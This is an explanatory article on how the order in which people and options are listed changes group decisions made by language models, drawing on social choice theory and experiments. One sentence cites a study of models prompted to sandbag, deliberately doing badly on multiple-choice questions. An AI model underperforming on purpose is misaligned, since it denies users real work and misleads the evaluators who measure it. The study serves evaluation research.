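# How the order of people and options changes group decisions made by language models

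## What it means for a group decision to depend on order

A group decision depends on order when listing the same people's preferences in a different order changes the outcome. This rarely happens with a show of hands, because counting from the left or the right of the room gives the same total. It does happen with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which take in a request as a single sequence of text. People now use these models to read what several people want and return one choice, a job previously done by a vote, a committee chair or the person organising a dinner.

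*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) studies a small version of that job, in which a model recommends one of five options to two users whose ratings conflict. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) studies a larger, related task, in which models read up to 2,000 short texts and report which of two labels is more common. Reordering the texts cannot change the right answer, yet all fifteen models were far more accurate under some orders than others.

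An aggregator is anything that turns several people's preferences into one decision. A voting rule is an aggregator, and so is a language model given the right prompt (the text a user sends it).

### Three colleagues and two restaurants

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla ask a language model to pick a restaurant for them. They might write, "The options are the Thai restaurant and the Italian restaurant. Ana prefers Thai. Ben prefers Thai. Carla prefers Italian. Choose one."

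That prompt lists two restaurants and three colleagues. Its writer has to put each list in some order, and the colleagues' wishes don't determine which. There are two ways to order the restaurants and six ways to order the colleagues, so twelve prompts describe the same dinner and the same 2 to 1 vote. With ten people and five options, there are more than 435 million equivalent prompts. An order effect is a change in the decision caused only by switching from one equivalent prompt to another.

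The order of each list can bias the decision independently. A model might favor the restaurant listed first, which is unfair to the other restaurants and their supporters, or it might give extra weight to the colleague listed first, which is unfair to the other colleagues. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has a separate condition for each kind of bias.

### Anonymity and neutrality

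When there are only two options, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* represents a vote for one as 1 and a vote for the other as −1. If 1 stands for Thai, the votes of the colleagues Ana, Ben and Carla, in that order, are ⟨1, 1, −1⟩. This list of everyone's preferences is called a profile. An aggregation rule *f* assigns a decision to every profile. Majority rule adds up the entries and takes the sign of the total. Here 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the group eats Thai.

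Anonymity requires the outcome to stay the same when people exchange their preferences:

*f*(1, 1, −1) = *f*(1, −1, 1) = *f*(−1, 1, 1).

If Ana and Carla trade opinions, there are still two votes for Thai, and who holds them should make no difference. Neutrality requires that when the options exchange places in everyone's preferences, they exchange places in the outcome too:

*f*(−*v*₁, −*v*₂, −*v*₃) = −*f*(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃).

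So if all three colleagues changed their minds, leaving two for Italian and one for Thai, a neutral rule that had chosen Thai would now have to choose Italian.

The same conditions apply to longer lists of options, where each person submits a ranking. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) write a profile of rankings as **P** = (*P*₁, …, *P*ₙ), a rearrangement of the voters as π, and a rearrangement of the options as σ. A rule *F* is anonymous if *F*(π(**P**)) = *F*(**P**) for every π, and neutral if *F*(σ(**P**)) = σ(*F*(**P**)) for every σ.

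Anonymity and neutrality are weak demands. A rule that always picks the restaurant with fewer votes satisfies both, because it treats all voters alike and both restaurants alike. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that accepts every possible profile, is anonymous and neutral, and responds positively to votes, meaning that extra support never hurts an option and always breaks a tie in its favour. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which treats AI systems as rules of this kind, points out that a system can be trivially anonymous, by ignoring everyone.

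Violating anonymity or neutrality is not always a fault. A jury that presumes innocence violates neutrality on purpose. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity always suits AI systems, since some people have more at stake in a decision than others. Both cases have a reason for the unequal treatment, but there seems to be no good reason to give Carla more say because her line was at the top of a message.

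### Place and name

The formulas identify voters only by number, but a prompt presents each voter's preference with a name and a position in the list, and either can affect the decision. The names and positions of the restaurants can affect it too. To satisfy anonymity and neutrality, a model's choice must not depend on any of these names or positions.

Reordering the entries in a prompt tests only the effect of position, because each person's name stays with their preference. Suppose the model picks Thai when Carla's line comes last and Italian when it comes first. The vote is 2 to 1 both times, so something other than the count changed the decision. Once chance is ruled out, a single case like this shows that the model does not treat people's entries alike. A switch caused by reordering the restaurants counts against neutrality in the same way.

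Stability proves much less, because a model can give the same answer in every order and still treat people or options unequally. A model that always followed Ana's preference would choose Thai food in all twelve versions of the prompt, even though this makes Ana a dictator. To detect this, a tester would have to keep the names in place and swap Ana's preference with Carla's. Sensitivity to names is a separate cause of unequal treatment and needs its own test. A model that chose Thai food whatever anyone said would also pass every reordering, but it would severely violate neutrality.

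Letter labels make the effect of order harder to isolate. Many prompts label the options A and B, and the labels usually stay in the same order when the options are swapped, so whichever restaurant comes first becomes option A. A model that tends to pick the letter A then gives the same answers as a model that tends to pick the first option. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), which studies models told to do badly on multiple-choice questions, acknowledges that its own design cannot distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. Distinguishing them requires prompts in which letters and positions vary independently.

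Testing every possible order is usually impractical. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained small neural networks, much simpler than language models, to copy standard voting rules in elections with up to 77 voters. They checked anonymity, which requires that the result not depend on who cast which vote, on 50 random rearrangements per profile, a tiny fraction of those possible. A network could pass all 50 and still fail on others, but a single failure proves that it violates anonymity. Failures were frequent, and networks that copied a rule's winners with high accuracy still markedly violated anonymity.

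### Measuring an order effect

Voting axioms are yes-or-no properties, but the output of AI systems varies from run to run, so Bachmann and colleagues argue that it makes more sense to count how often a violation occurs. Most of the counting methods come from research on LLM judges, which are language models that compare or score answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave an early definition of position bias as a propensity to favour certain positions over others. Position bias is thus an order effect with a direction, such as primacy, a bias towards what comes early, or recency, a bias towards what comes late.

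The basic tool is the swap test, which involves asking the same question again with a list rearranged and comparing the answers. Two restaurants can be swapped in only one way. Reversing a list of three colleagues leaves Ben in the middle, so it can miss an effect of the middle place. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) handle longer lists of candidates by using as many orders as there are candidates, so that each candidate occupies every place once.

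The flip rate is the share of cases in which the swap changes the decision. A second measure, the share of decisions that go to the first position, picks up direction. The two can come apart completely. Take 100 groups of colleagues, each choosing between two restaurants, and put every case to a model in both orders, which makes 200 decisions. Assume for the moment that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. When a swap flips the decision, the model must have chosen the same *place* twice, either first both times or second both times. Here are two imaginary models:

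| | Model with no favoured place | Model that favours the first place |
|---|---|---|
| Same restaurant in both orders | 60 cases | 60 cases |
| First-listed restaurant both times | 20 cases | 36 cases |
| Second-listed restaurant both times | 20 cases | 4 cases |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Decisions going to the first place | 100 of 200 (50%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |

Each of the 60 stable cases gives one win to the first position on the list and one to the second, so any imbalance must come from the flips. In the left-hand column, the flips favor each position equally, so the share of first-position wins is even. Order still decides the dinner for 40 of the 100 groups, which is a serious failure of neutrality. In the right-hand column, the flip rate is the same, but the restaurant at the top of the list has an advantage.

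Shi and colleagues combine the counts into a score they call preference fairness, which runs from −1 (every case flips towards the first place) to 1 (every case flips towards the second). They multiply the number of flips in each direction by that direction's share of all flips, subtract the first-place product from the second-place one, and rescale the result. The left-hand model scores 0. The right-hand model has 4 flips towards the second place and 36 towards the first, which gives 4 × 0.1 − 36 × 0.9 = −32. The lowest possible value is −100, so the rescaled score is −0.32.

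*Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses a simpler index, the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half. Among the judges it covers, the index ranges from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a judge always names a winner, the first answer's share can differ from one half by at most half the flip rate, so an index of 0.192 implies a flip rate of at least 38%. A judge with an index of 0.002 could still flip often.

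Some evidence suggests that the flip rate and the lopsidedness of a model's choices have different sources. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which tests 41 versions of small language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, finds that the flip rate varies with a model's accuracy and uncertainty, while the lopsidedness varies with its built-in leaning towards particular option letters.

### Order or chance?

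Unlike the imaginary models so far, real models usually generate text with some random sampling, so a decision that changes after a swap might have changed anyway. We therefore need a repeat baseline, which is how often the decision changes when exactly the same prompt is run again.

A model's choices can vary substantially even when the prompt stays the same. On 250 profiles built so that two standard rules disagreed about the best option, Du found that repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8.0% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.0% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When Du presented the same ratings as a choice of restaurant, the choice changed in 15.2%, 17.6% and 20.0% of cases respectively. Claude's choice changed most often under the new wording, but no more often than when the prompt was repeated, so its higher figure doesn't show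 that it is the model most easily swayed by wording. Du changed the wording here, not the order, but tests of order need the same baseline.

Let *a* be the probability that a model picks the Thai restaurant when it comes first, and *b* the probability when it comes second. If separate runs are independent, swapping the order changes the decision with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). Repeating a run in the same order changes it with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*) when the Thai restaurant comes first and 2*b*(1 − *b*) when it comes second. The swap rate minus the average of the two repeat rates is (*a* − *b*)².

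Because the excess is the square of the difference between *a* and *b*, a big order effect can produce only a modest excess. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6, moving the Thai restaurant down the list lowers its chance of being chosen by 30 percentage points, but the swap rate is 42% against an average repeat rate of 33%, an excess of only 9 points. The result also depends on which prompt is repeated. The second order has a repeat rate of 48%, which is higher than the swap rate, so a tester who repeated only that order would wrongly conclude that order had no effect. Du repeated only the original wording, so the Claude figures don't rule out an effect of wording either.

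If every case appears in both orders, the first-place share for a single case, by contrast, averages ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, so chance alone cannot move it away from 50% in the long run. But across many cases, positive and negative values of *a* − *b* cancel, as in the left-hand column of the table, while their squares do not.

The baseline is still necessary when the randomness is turned down. A model's temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and setting it to zero should in principle remove chance entirely. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes two judges that still changed individual verdicts between identical runs at temperature zero. The overall winner was the same in all ten runs, whichever answer came first. However, one of the two competitors was from a stronger tier, and a clear difference in quality can hide a position effect that would show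 up in close contests.

The term "flip rate" is easy to misread here. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a mean flip rate of 13.6% for two judges, defined as the share of repeated runs that depart from the most common verdict. Because the protocol also randomised which answer came first in each run, the figure doesn't separate the effect of swapping the answers from the variation that would occur if the order stayed the same.

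All of these measures also work for the order of people, but the neutral figure changes. With two options, a model without position bias chooses the first-listed one half the time. With people, the natural measure is how often the decision matches the first-listed person's preference. Ana or Ben, who both want Thai, comes first in four of the six possible orders of Ana, Ben and Carla, so a model that always follows the majority matches the first-listed person 67% of the time. A model that always follows the first-listed person matches that person 100% of the time, but it goes against the majority only in the two orders that begin with Carla.

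## When a single fair answer is impossible: ties and symmetry

Some order effects are unavoidable. When a group's preferences balance exactly, an aggregator that must name one winner has to treat either the people or the options unequally, and list order is one thing that can decide the winner.

### Two people and two restaurants

Suppose Ben drops out of the dinner. Ana wants Thai, Carla wants Italian, and they need one restaurant. If a rule picks Thai and the two women then swap preferences, so that Ana wants Italian and Carla wants Thai, anonymity requires the rule to pick Thai again, because each restaurant still has one vote. But swapping the two restaurants in both women's preferences produces the same new profile, and neutrality then requires the rule to pick Italian. No rule can do both, and the same contradiction arises if the rule first picks Italian.

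*Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives this proof of the ANR impossibility, named after anonymity, neutrality and resolvability. A resolvable, or resolute, rule always names exactly one winner. If Ana and Carla exchange preferences in a prompt, a language model violates anonymity if its choice changes and neutrality if its choice stays the same. Failing one of these two conditions on a tied profile is therefore not evidence of a defect in the model.

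In *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026) consider resolute rules that treat two candidates alike and never penalise a candidate for gaining a vote. With two voters, every such rule is a dictatorship, so giving up anonymity means letting one person decide every vote. Suppose the rule sides with Ana when she wants Thai and Carla wants Italian. Neutrality then makes it side with Ana when their wishes are reversed, and when they agree, she also gets what she wants.

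Larger groups can more often settle ties fairly, if fairness requires only equal influence. Dhar and colleagues describe a rule for six voters that follows the majority and settles 3 to 3 splits with a list of ten winning trios. Of any two opposing trios, exactly one is on the list, and each voter belongs to five of the ten. The rule isn't anonymous, since two voters who exchange preferences can change the result, but all six have the same influence. Whether such a rule exists depends on the number of voters and on how influence is measured. The Banzhaf index is the chance that a voter's choice decides the result when all combinations of the other votes are equally likely. Rules that equalise it exist for every number of voters except 2, 4 and 8. The Shapley–Shubik index is the chance that a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one when voters join in random order. No rule equalises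 it when the number of voters is 2 or any higher power of two.

### May's theorem

Allowing ties removes the contradiction. This let May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, show that majority rule is the only anonymous and neutral rule for two options that also responds positively to votes. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) gives May's original definitions, in which votes and group decisions can be 1, −1 or 0. A 0 means indifference for a voter and a tie for the group. May required the rule to be "decisive", meaning only that every profile has one definite output, which can be a tie.

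The proof in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) is short. An even split must produce a tie, by the symmetry argument above. For an uneven split, suppose Thai has five votes and Italian three, but the rule chooses Italian or declares a tie. By anonymity and neutrality, the rule must then choose Thai or declare a tie whenever Italian has five votes and Thai three. Now suppose two Thai supporters switch to Italian, making the count 5 to 3 for Italian. Thai must then win or tie. But Italian was already winning or tied before it gained two votes, so positive responsiveness makes it the sole winner. This is a contradiction, so Thai must win the original vote.

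Majority rule never ties when the number of people is odd and no one is indifferent, so the three colleagues in the first example had a fair answer. An even-sized group can tie, and a prompt that ends "Choose one" then leaves no fair answer because it rules out 0, the answer for a tie.

### Three people in a circle

A third option brings the problem back for odd-sized groups. Suppose Ben returns and the colleagues add an Indian restaurant:

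- Ana ranks Thai first, Italian second, Indian third.
- Ben ranks Italian first, Indian second, Thai third.
- Carla ranks Indian first, Thai second, Italian third.

Two of the three prefer Thai to Italian, two prefer Italian to Indian, and two prefer Indian to Thai. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

If we replace Thai with Italian, Italian with Indian, and Indian with Thai in every ranking, Ana's new ranking is Ben's old one, Ben's is Carla's, and Carla's is Ana's. If the rule picked Thai before, neutrality requires it to pick Italian now. But anonymity requires it to pick Thai again, because the group has submitted the same three rankings as before. The same conflict arises if the rule picked either of the other two restaurants before.

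The rule fails because the rankings are exactly balanced. A majority cycle without that balance is less of an obstacle. If four people share Ana's ranking, three share Ben's and two share Carla's, the majorities still form a cycle, but a fair rule can choose Thai because its only defeat, by 5 to 4, is the narrowest.

Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general version of this result that also covers chess tournaments and sports leagues. If swapping two contestants, and possibly rearranging others, leaves all the available information unchanged, a rule that treats contestants alike cannot break the tie between them. Whether a tie can be broken therefore depends on what information the rule may use. If Carla mentions a nut allergy and the Thai menu is full of peanuts, a model can choose Italian for that reason, without relying on names or positions.

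### Which group sizes have a fair rule

The economist Hervé Moulin worked out when the three conditions are compatible, assuming each person submits a strict ranking. Ozkes and Sanver (2020) state two versions of the result in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*. Let *n* be the number of people and *m* the number of options.

1. An anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists if and only if *m* cannot be written as a sum of divisors of *n* that are greater than 1. The same divisor may appear more than once in the sum.
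2. Such a rule can also be Pareto efficient, meaning that it never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one, if and only if *n* has no prime divisor less than or equal to *m*.

In *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, Bubboloni and Gori (2015) write the second condition in an equivalent form: *n* and *m*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *m*) have no common divisor except 1. For two or more options, the conditions give the following results.

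| People | Numbers of options with an anonymous, neutral, resolute rule | The same, if the rule must be efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | every odd number | none |
| 3 | every number not divisible by 3 | 2 |
| 4 | every odd number | none |
| 5 | every number not divisible by 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | none | none |
| 15 | 2, 4, 7 | 2 |

The case of fifteen people and eight options shows why divisors matter. Eight options can form a ring of three and a ring of five, and both 3 and 5 divide 15. A relabelling that moves every option one place round its ring therefore brings them all back to where they started after fifteen steps. Suppose the first person has any ranking, and each later person has the previous person's ranking with the relabelling applied. Relabelling the whole profile once more only passes the rankings from person to person, so anonymity requires the winner to stay the same. But the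 relabelling moves every option, so neutrality requires the winner to change, and no rule that always picks a single winner can satisfy both.

The proof of the converse also uses symmetry. Two options are interchangeable if some relabelling of the options turns one into the other and leaves the profile's collection of rankings unchanged. This sorts the options into sets, and the size of each set divides the number of people. If the number of options, *m*, isn't a sum of such divisors greater than 1, at least one option is in a set of its own. A rule can choose that option, and its counterpart in every relabelled version of the profile, without contradiction.

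Ozkes and Sanver give a rule for the efficient case that works whenever any rule can. It keeps only the options with the most first choices, deletes the others from everyone's ranking, and repeats this until nothing changes. The surviving options all have the same number of first choices, so the number of survivors divides *n*. If no number from 2 to *m* divides *n*, there can be only one survivor.

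The first row of the table covers two people choosing among five options, which is the group size in Du's experiments. If the two people submit rankings, a fair rule exists, but it cannot be efficient.

### When symmetry selects the worst option

Suppose one person ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*. Exchanging *a* and *b* turns each person's ranking into the other's, so an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule can choose neither *a* nor *b*. It must choose *c*, which both people rank last. Six of the 36 ways two people can rank three options have this form.

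Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *The finer structure of resolute, neutral, and anonymous social choice correspondences*, prove more generally that if the options outnumber the smallest prime divisor of the number of people, every such rule sometimes chooses an option that everyone ranks near the bottom. Established voting methods avoid this by declaring a tie. Bubboloni and Gori consider groups in which half the members rank *a* first and *b* second, the other half reverse the two, and everyone agrees on the rest. Four well-known methods, including the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, declare a tie between *a* and *b*.

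If a language model must choose one option, picking *a* because it is listed first would serve both people better than picking *c*, so an order effect is better here than perfect symmetry.

### How often the problem arises

Exact balance is common in small groups. If each person is equally likely to support either of two options, a pair splits evenly half the time, a group of ten about 25% of the time, and a group of a hundred about 8% of the time. When three people rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6%, form the cycle from which no fair rule can pick a single winner.

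People don't choose their rankings by chance alone, so *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) uses a more demanding model. An adversary sets the probability that each person submits each ranking, within certain limits, and the rankings are then drawn independently. If those limits allow all rankings to be equally likely, the tie-breaking method matters a great deal. When a rule awards points by rank and breaks ties with a fixed list of options or a fixed person's ranking, its worst-case probability of violating anonymity or neutrality falls no faster than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people. Halving that probability therefore requires a group at least four times as large.

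Xia proposes a better tie-break. It sets aside any rankings that were submitted by equal numbers of people, then uses the most popular remaining ranking to decide. With four options, the probability of a violation then falls at least as fast as 1/*n*⁶. Both results describe what happens as groups grow, so they give little assurance for a group as small as two people.

In the 2022 paper, Xia shows that every anonymous and neutral rule that permits ties has a "most equitable" tie-break, which violates anonymity or neutrality only at profiles where every possible tie-break would. By the same standard, an order effect in a group decision made by language models is avoidable at any other profile.

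### Breaking the tie

Bubboloni and Gori describe two standard ways to break a tie. A committee can fix a ranking of the options in advance, which violates neutrality, or let one member's preferences decide, which violates anonymity. A prompt lists the restaurants and the people in some order, and a model could accidentally use either order to break a tie. The table shows how four deterministic models would respond to changes in the prompt when Ana wants Thai and Carla wants Italian.

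| The model sides with | Restaurants trade places in the list | People trade places in the list | Ana and Carla exchange preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first-listed restaurant | choice changes | same choice | same choice |
| the first-listed person | same choice | choice changes | choice changes |
| Ana, wherever she appears | same choice | same choice | choice changes |
| Thai, wherever it appears | same choice | same choice | same choice |

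All four models are unfair to someone, but reordering the lists exposes only the first two.

Unequal power can also be open and deliberate. Bubboloni and Gori show that a committee that gives its president a special status can always refine an anonymous and neutral rule into one that picks a single winner and still treats the options alike and the other members alike. The members then know who holds the tie-break, whereas colleagues who ask a chatbot to choose probably don't know that the order of their names might matter.

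The first of two ways to keep both anonymity and neutrality is to return the tie. Ozkes and Sanver show that with *n* people and *m* options, for every divisor *d* of *n* that is no larger than *m*, an efficient rule that keeps both properties must produce a *d*-way tie at some profile of preferences. Six people choosing among five options must sometimes face two-way and three-way ties, but they never need a four-way or five-way one. A language model can also return a tie if the prompt lets it answer that Thai and Italian are level, though the colleagues still have to choose.

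The other way is to draw lots. The two conditions then apply to each option's probability of winning. At a 1 to 1 split, each restaurant must win with probability one half, and in the three-person cycle, each must win with probability one third. The procedure is fair before the draw, even though the result favors one side.

Language models usually sample their answers, but this amounts to a fair lottery only if the probabilities are right. In a fair lottery between Ana and Carla, the model would pick Thai half the time, whichever restaurant and whichever colleague the prompt lists first. Two runs of the same prompt would then disagree half the time. A model that picks the first-listed restaurant 90% of the time also gives varied answers, but each run is heavily biased. Du's repeated runs don't show whether models draw lots fairly, because the profiles weren't built to be symmetric ties.

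The user can add the missing fairness by shuffling the lists before each request. If a model always picks the first-listed restaurant, a random order gives Thai and Italian equal chances. But shuffling doesn't stop a minority from overriding a clear majority. If a model always follows the first-listed person, shuffling the names turns it into a random dictatorship, in which each person has the same chance of deciding for everyone. That is anonymous and neutral in its probabilities, but when Ana and Ben want Thai and Carla wants Italian, Carla still gets her way a third of the time.

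### Tie-breaks and overturned majorities

A resolute rule, which always picks a single winner, must break a 1 to 1 tie somehow, and an order effect is one way to do it. Majority rule needs no tie-break for a 2 to 1 vote, so an order effect that reverses the result overrides the majority. The flip rate, which is the share of cases where reversing the order changes the answer, can hide this difference. If 40 of 100 test cases are exact ties, a model that breaks every tie in favour of the first-listed option and otherwise follows the majority has a flip rate of 40%. Another model could have the same flip rate on a set with no ties, and each of its flips would mean that the minority won in one of the two orders.

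An experiment can separate the two by varying the margin. If first place in a list is worth some number of extra votes to the option listed there, reversing the list changes the decision only when the leading option's margin is smaller than that bonus. A bonus of half a vote affects only ties, while a bonus of one and a half votes also overturns margins of one. The margin at which reversing the list stops changing the decision therefore measures the bias in votes.

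A tester would build profiles with margins of zero, one, two and more, run each in every order or a balanced sample of orders, and subtract the repeat baseline separately at each margin. The groups need to vary in size, because ten people who all take sides can produce only even margins. A pure tie-break produces excess flips only at a margin of zero.

The preferences also need equally strong wording. "Ana would love Thai" and "Carla leans towards Italian" are tied in votes but arguably not in strength of preference, so a model might have good reason to choose Thai. With three or more options, the safest comparison is a case where more than half the group ranks the same option first.

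### Order effects that begin before the vote

So far, people's stated preferences have stayed fixed while their order in the prompt changed. Order can also affect the preferences people state. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) study this for approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of options and the option with the most approvals wins. Approval voting is anonymous and neutral, but the order in which voters see the options can still change the winner.

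In this model, each voter has a fixed ranking and a fixed view of which options are acceptable. Voters see the options one at a time and approve an option only if it is acceptable and better than every earlier option. They cannot withdraw an approval. The best option seen so far thus acts as an anchor, a reference point that makes later options look worse.

Suppose two of five voters prefer project *a*, three prefer project *b*, and all five find both acceptable. If each voter sees their favourite first, they approve only that one, and *b* wins 3 to 2. If everyone sees *a* first, its two supporters approve only *a*, while the other three approve *a* and then *b*, so *a* wins 5 to 3 although nobody's ranking has changed.

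Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a rule anchor-proof if its winners never depend on the presentation order. They prove that only constant rules, which give the same result whatever the ballots contain, are anchor-proof. Under any other rule, there is some set of ballots in which changing one voter's ballot changes the result. If that voter has the anchoring bias, a different presentation order can cause that change, even if no other voter is biased.

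Some profiles are still safe. If voters accept only their favourite, order has no effect under any approval-based rule. When one option has the most first choices, approval voting is safe exactly when those first choices outnumber the voters who accept any single rival. In the example, *b* has three first choices but all five voters accept *a*, so *b* is vulnerable. If only *a*'s two supporters accepted *a*, *b* would win in every order. The nomination rule, under which every option with at least one approval wins, is safe exactly when every option that anyone accepts is also somebody's favourite.

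How far an organiser can exploit the order depends on what they know about voters' preferences. A manipulation is safe if the chosen order does at least as well for the organiser as every alternative in every situation they consider possible. By this strict standard, an organiser who knows nothing about voters' preferences cannot safely manipulate approval voting or the nomination rule. Knowing only how many voters accept each option, or how many rank it first, can be enough to make manipulation safe. Without a safe order, an organiser willing to take a risk could still show a favoured project first to everyone, which guarantees it an approval from every voter who finds it acceptable.

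These results assume a rule of behaviour, which Fioravanti and Terzopoulou motivate with evidence that people judge things by contrast with what they have just seen. In this model, presentation order would not affect a method that collected full rankings, but only because the model assumes that order doesn't change voters' rankings. Randomising the order evens out the advantage on average, but the order voters happened to see can still decide any single vote. A swap test on a language model that aggregates the ballots cannot detect this kind of order effect, because presentation order has already shaped the ballots before the language model receives them.

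## Counting tests: does every person's entry carry the same weight?

When a vote isn't tied, majority rule gives one right answer, whatever order the prompt lists the voters in. This makes order effects easier to identify than in ties. Swapping the order can change the model's decision only if the model is wrong in at least one of the two orders, so a model that is wrong 3% of the time in each order has a flip rate of at most 6%. If a model is reliably more accurate in one order than in another, the order must be the cause, because nothing else differs.

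Most experiments of this kind use long lists of short texts instead of votes. Each text serves as a vote, but the model has to work out which side the text counts for.

### Two thousand texts and one majority

In the most direct of these experiments, Chen and colleagues asked fifteen language models to name the more common of two labels. The main version put 2,000 numbered texts into one prompt, 1,100 with one label and 900 with the other. The five tasks used maths problems with an odd or even answer, snippets that name a person or a place, tweets that contain the word "the" once or more than once, positive or negative phrases from film reviews, and sentences in which "java" means a programming language or a place. They instructed the models to classify every text separately, count each label and return only the more common one.

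A model could reach a wrong total by misreading the texts. To limit this, Chen and colleagues first gave each candidate text on its own to two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and kept only the texts that both classified correctly. At least 90% of the candidates passed in every task. The margin of 200 also makes random mistakes unlikely to change which side has the majority. A model that misclassified one text in ten at random would count about 1,080 texts for the majority, 990 of them correctly and 90 by mistake. The standard deviation of that count is about 13, so the chance of it falling to 1,000 or below is around one in a billion.

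The same 2,000 texts then appear in seven order patterns. Two patterns put the majority in one block, at the start or at the end. Two others split one label's texts into halves and place them before and after the other label's texts. In the two "soft" patterns, the labels alternate through most of the list, and only the 200 surplus majority texts are grouped together. The last pattern is a random shuffle.

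The right-hand columns of the table show the calculated results for a hypothetical model that reads only the first 200 texts.

| Pattern | Order of the texts | Majority and minority texts among the first 200 | Answer based on those 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority first | 1,100 majority, 900 minority | 200 and 0 | right |
| Majority last | 900 minority, 1,100 majority | 0 and 200 | wrong |
| Majority at the edges | 550 majority, 900 minority, 550 majority | 200 and 0 | right |
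| Majority in the middle | 450 minority, 1,100 majority, 450 minority | 0 and 200 | wrong |
| Soft, surplus at the edges | 100 majority, 1,800 alternating, 100 majority | 150 and 50 | right |
| Soft, surplus in the middle | 900 alternating, 200 majority, 900 alternating | 100 and 100 | a tie, which is wrong |
| Random | shuffled | about 110 and 90 | right about 92% of the time |

This model would look competent on shuffled lists. On sorted lists, it would be either always right or always wrong, even though it read the same number of texts each time and classified every one correctly.

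### How accuracy changed with order

The real models resembled it surprisingly closely. Most had their highest accuracy when the majority came first. Accuracy often fell below the level for shuffled lists when the majority came last or in the middle. Counting only valid answers, each of the fifteen models was at least 40 percentage points more accurate on its best pattern than on its worst. The table shows eight of them, tested in May 2026.

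| Model | Accuracy across all orders | Gap between best and worst order | Runs with no valid answer | Gap if no answer counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 40.0 points | 1.1% | 40.0 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 46.7 points | 0% | 46.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2% | 50.0 points | 0% | 50.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1% | 70.0 points | 0% | 70.0 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0% | 90.0 points | 2.2% | 90.0 points |
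| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 64.0% | 91.1 points | 28.1% | 63.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.6% | 50.0 points | 88.9% | 20.0 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.1% | 100.0 points | 95.2% | 6.7 points |

Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 90 points means that it was right at least 90% of the time in its best order and at most 10% of the time in its worst. Its average of 61% doesn't show this difference. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 mean much less, because both models usually ran out of space before they reached an answer.

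Choosing the best and worst of seven patterns after the fact exaggerates the gap between them. Each sorted pattern had 30 runs per model, covering five tasks and three selections of texts, with each label in turn as the majority. If order had no effect and a model were right 75% of the time, the expected gap with 30 independent runs per pattern would still be about 20 points. The smallest gaps therefore deserve some caution, but chance cannot explain gaps of 70 or 90 points, or why so many models favoured the same pattern. The effect came from the position of the blocks. When Chen and colleagues reshuffled the texts within their blocks 50 times for three models, accuracy did not differ significantly from that in the original lists.

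More than half of the models did worst when the majority was in the middle. The imaginary reader of 200 texts cannot explain this, since it fails equally with the majority in the middle or at the end. A model that gives most weight to the start of the list and some to the end would show this pattern, because the minority fills both the start and the end when the majority is in the middle.

### Shorter lists and wider margins

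Chen and colleagues repeated the test with as few as 100 texts and with majorities of up to 90%. Putting the majority first still gave an advantage at 100 texts. The advantage generally grew with longer lists and narrower majorities, mainly because accuracy fell when the majority came in the middle or at the end.

If a model counts every text but gives more weight to some positions than others, a small difference in weight can reverse a close vote but not a lopsided one. With a 55% majority in the middle, the 900 outer texts outweigh the 1,100 inner ones once an outer text counts for more than 1.22 times as much as an inner one. The ratio has to exceed 1.5 for a 60% majority and 9 for a 90% majority.

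The length of the list also seems to matter because models skip texts when the list is long. Four of the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and the share of the numbered texts that they mentioned fell from nearly all at 100 and 200 texts to below 20% at 2,000. But the order effect at 100 texts suggests that skipping isn't the only cause of the effect, unless it came entirely from models whose reasoning was hidden.

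Random shuffling can miss all of this. A few months earlier, the same team had reported in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) that order made little difference. They gave sixteen models between 2 and 2,000 items to add up or count, and success rates hardly changed when they reshuffled one selection of items twice. Shuffling spreads both labels fairly evenly through a list, so the first 200 entries are a decent sample of the whole, and reshuffling replaces them with a similar sample. The comparison also used overall success rates, which can stay level while some answers become correct and others become wrong.

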